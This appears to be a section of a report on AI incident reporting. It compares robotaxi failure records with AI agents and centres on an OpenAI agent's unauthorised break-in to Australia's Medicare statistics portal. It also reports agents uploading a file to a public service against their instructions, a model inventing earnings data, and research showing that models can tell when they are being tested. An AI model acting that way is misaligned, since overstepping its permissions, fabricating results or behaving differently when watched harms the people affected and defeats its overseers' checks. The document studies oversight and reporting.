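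Voluntary disclosure comes closer to recording unmet expectations. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, came with six reports of misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several of them, including two that could be reported whether or not anyone was injured. In one, agents working together uploaded a workbook to a public hosting service, although their instructions limited them to local files. In the other, a model invented earnings data it could not find.

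Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally include complex cases that involve third parties, have no target. The scheme is therefore slowest for the events that outsiders have most reason to hear about. It also has no public channel for outsiders to flag a case, at least as Fried and Sabin describe it.

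The AI Incident Database has the widest definition of an incident, which includes any "near harm event". *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the database as of March 2025. Companies rarely add to the press accounts, and only 5.8% of new incidents have received an official response since the editors began recording them in 2023.

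Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures than for finding technical causes. They mention one exception among AI incidents, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Another researcher could identify 24 sources of risk in that case because transport investigators had published detailed reports. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

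### The Medicare portal breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The fullest public account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models. It had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI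 said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare | 83 |
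| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 23 | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and the email sat there for almost 36 hours. Most of the delay came earlier. For up to 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and for at least another 29 days it knew but did not tell the agency.

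OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to share even partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

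A deadline like the EU's would have shortened only part of this delay. Fifteen days from August 12 is August 27, two weeks before the email, and OpenAI would have had no reason to wait because it could have filed an incomplete first report. But a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the 54 days before that. A company that rarely checks its agents' logs would also become aware of fewer incidents, and so have fewer deadlines to meet.

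None of the legal duties described above clearly applied. The breach injured nobody, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The Australian government is considering whether to require reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome such a requirement.

### Classifying the breach

The four-question procedure used for the vehicle cases also works for AI agents, with one adjustment. It covers what the agent had registered about the data, its permissions and its instructions, instead of what the vehicle detected.

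The portal offered statistics to the public, and its server also held internal program files and settings. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had read some of these and created a small test file.

Nobody has published the agent's own record of its steps, so the evidence of what it registered is indirect. It had just failed to get non-public data elsewhere, and at the portal it did things an ordinary visitor would not do, so it had probably registered that the public pages did not offer what it was looking for. This does not establish that it registered that it had no permission to look further.

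Under the labelling test used for vehicles, a failure counts as a perception error if a correct description of the situation would have changed what the agent did. Not noticing that the files were internal would count as one. But an agent that had to go around the public pages to reach the files had most likely noticed that they were internal and carried on anyway.

Services Australia could reasonably expect visitors to use only what the portal offered them. This expectation was normative, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that the company's models had no authorisation. The empirical expectation is weaker, because a government agency's security staff expect attempted break-ins all the time, but they had less reason to expect one from a tool looking up health spending. OpenAI's staff presumably expected a summary of public figures.

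The breach is therefore best classified as an unmet expectation, mainly a normative one. This classification is provisional because, as with Cruise's account of the fire truck collision, nearly all the evidence comes from the company responsible. If the log showed that the agent had mistaken the files for public ones, the breach would instead count as a perception error.

### Can the label excuse a wrong goal?

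"Unmet expectation" is a mild term for breaking into a government server. It could suggest that the agent meant well and merely lacked a rule about government websites. A critic could object that the term hides the more serious possibility that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

The Medicare breach has several possible explanations. The agent may have treated everything it could technically reach as permitted, in which case clearer instructions might be enough. It may have recognised the boundary but prioritised finishing the task. Or its training may have rewarded high scores so consistently that it pursued them regardless of what people wanted. In that last case, a new rule about government websites would fix the visible problem but not its cause, and similar problems would appear elsewhere.

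This objection is weaker for cars, because engineers can inspect a conventional planner's cost function and correct it, for instance by adding a penalty for delaying an ambulance. An agent's priorities come largely from training, and nobody can inspect them the same way.

The objection is right that the label can't settle why an agent acted as it did. The label describes how an event relates to what people expected, so a harmless misunderstanding and a dangerous goal can get the same label. An incident report on an agent therefore needs a separate entry for the agent's goal, based on evidence such as whether the agent had been told about the limit it broke. The agents that uploaded the workbook were explicitly told to use only local files, so they probably didn't break the rule out of ignorance.

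Developers can also repeat the task with the limit stated clearly. If the agent still crosses it, missing information was not the cause. If the agent stays within the limit, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may respect only limits that are stated explicitly.

One research design makes the distinction easier to see. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built simulated agents that move around a small town with traffic lights, police officers and fires. Before deciding whether to break a rule, each agent uses a language model to score five factors from 1 to 100. Two of them are Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. The others are the risk of breaking the rule, the benefit, and a "legitimacy" score ℓ, which depends on three tests:

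- Would obeying the rule cause real harm?
- Is the violation as small as possible?
- Is there no permitted way to achieve the same result?

Each agent has a threshold τ and must obey the rule whenever the legitimacy ℓ of breaking it is below τ, however large the benefit. For example, an agent may cross on a red light to escape a fire but not because it is late. The researchers tested the design in three scenarios with four language models. When they removed the legitimacy requirement, the agents made mistakes similar to those of ordinary agents.

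The Medicare agent would have failed these tests. If it had stayed out of the server, its answer about medical spending would have been incomplete, but nobody would have been harmed. Breaking in was out of proportion to that gap, and the agent could instead have reported that the figures were not public.

Scores like these might also help an investigator, because a high normative score followed by a violation would suggest that the agent recognised the norm and broke it anyway. But a language model produces both the scores and the decision, so the scores may offer a plausible explanation for the decision without having caused it. The simulated town is also much simpler than the internet, because the researchers decided in advance which rules applied in the town.

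### What the vehicle records suggest for agents

Reporting schemes for agents should accept reports from the people an agent affects. In San Francisco in 2023, the fire department counted 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, while the companies' own counts included six involving first responders. Similarly, according to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI decided that the incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access", but the institute might have judged it differently. However, outsiders need to know whose agent it is to report it. A robotaxi has a licence plate, but a website's owner may be unable to tell an agent from any other visitor, so a public channel would work much better if agents identified their operators.

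A report should also include the information the system had and the instruction it was following. Investigators could reconstruct the school bus violation of January 12 because they knew what question the car had sent to the remote assistant and what the assistant had answered. The equivalent for an agent would be the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any text from a website or another agent that influenced the action. Publishing all of this could expose users' private work, so a regulator could hold the full log and publish only a few standard fields, such as whether an explicit instruction prohibited the action.

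Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of exposure. The fire department's 55 reports could be converted to a rate of about 22 per million miles only because Cruise had published its mileage. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions" of runs. As a hypothetical example, 100 incidents in two billion runs would be a rate of one in 20 million. If only 1% of those runs could reach the live internet, and so affect an outside website, the rate among them would be one in 200,000. In this example, the rate changes a hundredfold depending on which runs count as exposure. Developers should therefore publish the number of runs with access to outside systems as well as the total.

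Monitoring schemes should record when people step in, and why. Disengagements per mile became a poor measure partly because companies defined reportable disengagements differently, and interruptions of agents are just as easy to misread. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

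The most likely explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something looks wrong. If so, a higher interruption rate can reflect better supervision rather than a worse agent. The study also found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic was studying its own product, however, and coders who watch an agent work may not be typical users. A useful log would separate corrections of dangerous actions from changes of mind and impatience. It would also record the agent's requests for help and the answers it received.

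Stopping can itself cause harm. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked streets while they waited for people to confirm that they could proceed. An AI agent takes up no space, but it can also cause problems by stopping partway through a task. If it is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 6,000, neither database is complete, and staff may not notice until a customer calls. An agent that needs approval at 2 a.m. could leave the records in that state until morning. Developers can reduce the harm by having the agent finish or undo the current step before it stops, unless the step itself may be doing damage. The incident record should include what the agent left unfinished, whom it notified and how long it waited.

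Counting should continue after a developer announces a fix. Most of the school bus violations that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said its fix was complete. OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. If break-ins had previously happened once in 200,000 comparable runs, then by the rule of three, outsiders would need to see about 600,000 runs without one to confirm an improvement.

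Blocking the internet complicates this test, because agents can't break into outside websites they can't reach. A clean record in those environments would show that the block works, but not how the same agents behave when a customer gives them access. Each count should therefore include the model's version and the access it had, so that readers don't mistake a change in access for a change in behaviour.

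### Sorting failures automatically

Companies may have far more logs than people can read. Information Age reports that OpenAI is using AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year at that rate.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, developed a method for the next step, sorting known failures into types without deciding the types in advance. The software starts with video from around the moment of each failure. It works outwards from that moment and saves space by keeping only frames that differ enough from the last one kept. A model that can interpret images explains in writing what went wrong. A language model then groups the explanations into types. It does this several times with differently worded instructions and merges the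 results, because a single grouping can depend too much on the wording. Finally, the software assigns each failure to the types that fit it and flags any failure that fits none.

The researchers tested the method on kitchen robots, dashcam videos of car crashes, and robots navigating offices. The kitchen data allowed the most rigorous check because experts had already labelled the causes of failure. The researchers used a language model to score agreement, and the automatic explanations matched the experts' in 76% of 100 simulated failures but only 57% of 30 failures with a real robot. The resulting failure types included one for perception and several for planning and control, roughly the distinction used here for vehicles. The software also had the robot's action plan, which helped it separate bad plans from bad execution.

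If 43% of the software's explanations are wrong, the counts could be badly distorted. Suppose 80% of an agent's failures are unmet expectations and 20% are perception errors. If every wrong explanation put a failure in the opposite category, the software would report about 54% and 46%. Some wrong explanations would still lead to the right category, so the distortion would probably be smaller. But a regulator would be unwise to compare two companies on such figures without having people check a sample.

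The researchers also did not test software agents. The method might be easier to apply to agents in one respect, because their logs are mostly text and don't require interpreting images. But it starts from failures that someone has already found and the time each occurred, and in the Medicare case, finding the failure took up to 54 days. The method also calculates each type's share of all failures, not its rate per run, so the exposure figures would have to come from elsewhere.

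### Where the comparison fails

Drivers in one place learn largely the same traffic code, and signs and signals display much of it. An agent faces expectations from its developer, its user, the user's employer and the owner of every website it visits. These people may never have agreed on anything, and the website's owner often doesn't know that the user exists. For example, a user may want an agent to compare prices on a shop's website where the terms forbid automated visits but other companies' software visits every day. This resembles the conflict between the speed limit and the speed of traffic, except that drivers can see both the posted limit and how fast others are driving.

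Road incidents also have witnesses, such as an ambulance crew that knows a robotaxi is in the way even if nobody writes it down. By contrast, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. Public reporting channels would miss events like that, so developers also need a duty to search their logs and tell the people affected.

Past incidents are easier to find with agents than with vehicles, because a developer that keeps complete logs can search them months later, whereas nobody can review an obstruction that wasn't filmed. But the logs of agents in use contain customers' work, which may be confidential, and searching all of it would intrude on many people who have done nothing wrong. The search may also become harder. Uuk writes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are more difficult to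 monitor.

AI agents also do more varied work than vehicles. A mile is an imperfect unit of exposure, but it is roughly comparable across cars. One agent run may answer a question in ten seconds, while another may rewrite a company's accounts over several hours, so even a good incident rate per run would hide large differences between fields. Judging what people could reasonably expect of an agent also takes knowledge of the field. A fire chief can say whether a car got in the way, but it may take an accountant to spot an improper ledger entry, or a nurse to spot an unsafe change to a ward's rota.

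Tests are a less certain guide to how agents behave in use. The Medicare agent was working in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation environment without the usual safeguards, so its behaviour may overstate the danger from public products. Tests can also understate the danger, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better in it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This makes good test results less reassuring, although it doesn't prove that models act differently when tested.

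Car software can behave differently in tests too. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. Engineers had written that code deliberately, and investigators could look for it. An agent might learn a similar habit in training without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no line of code to find. Incident reports should therefore state whether an event happened in testing or in use and, for tests, whether the log contains any sign that the agent had recognised the test.
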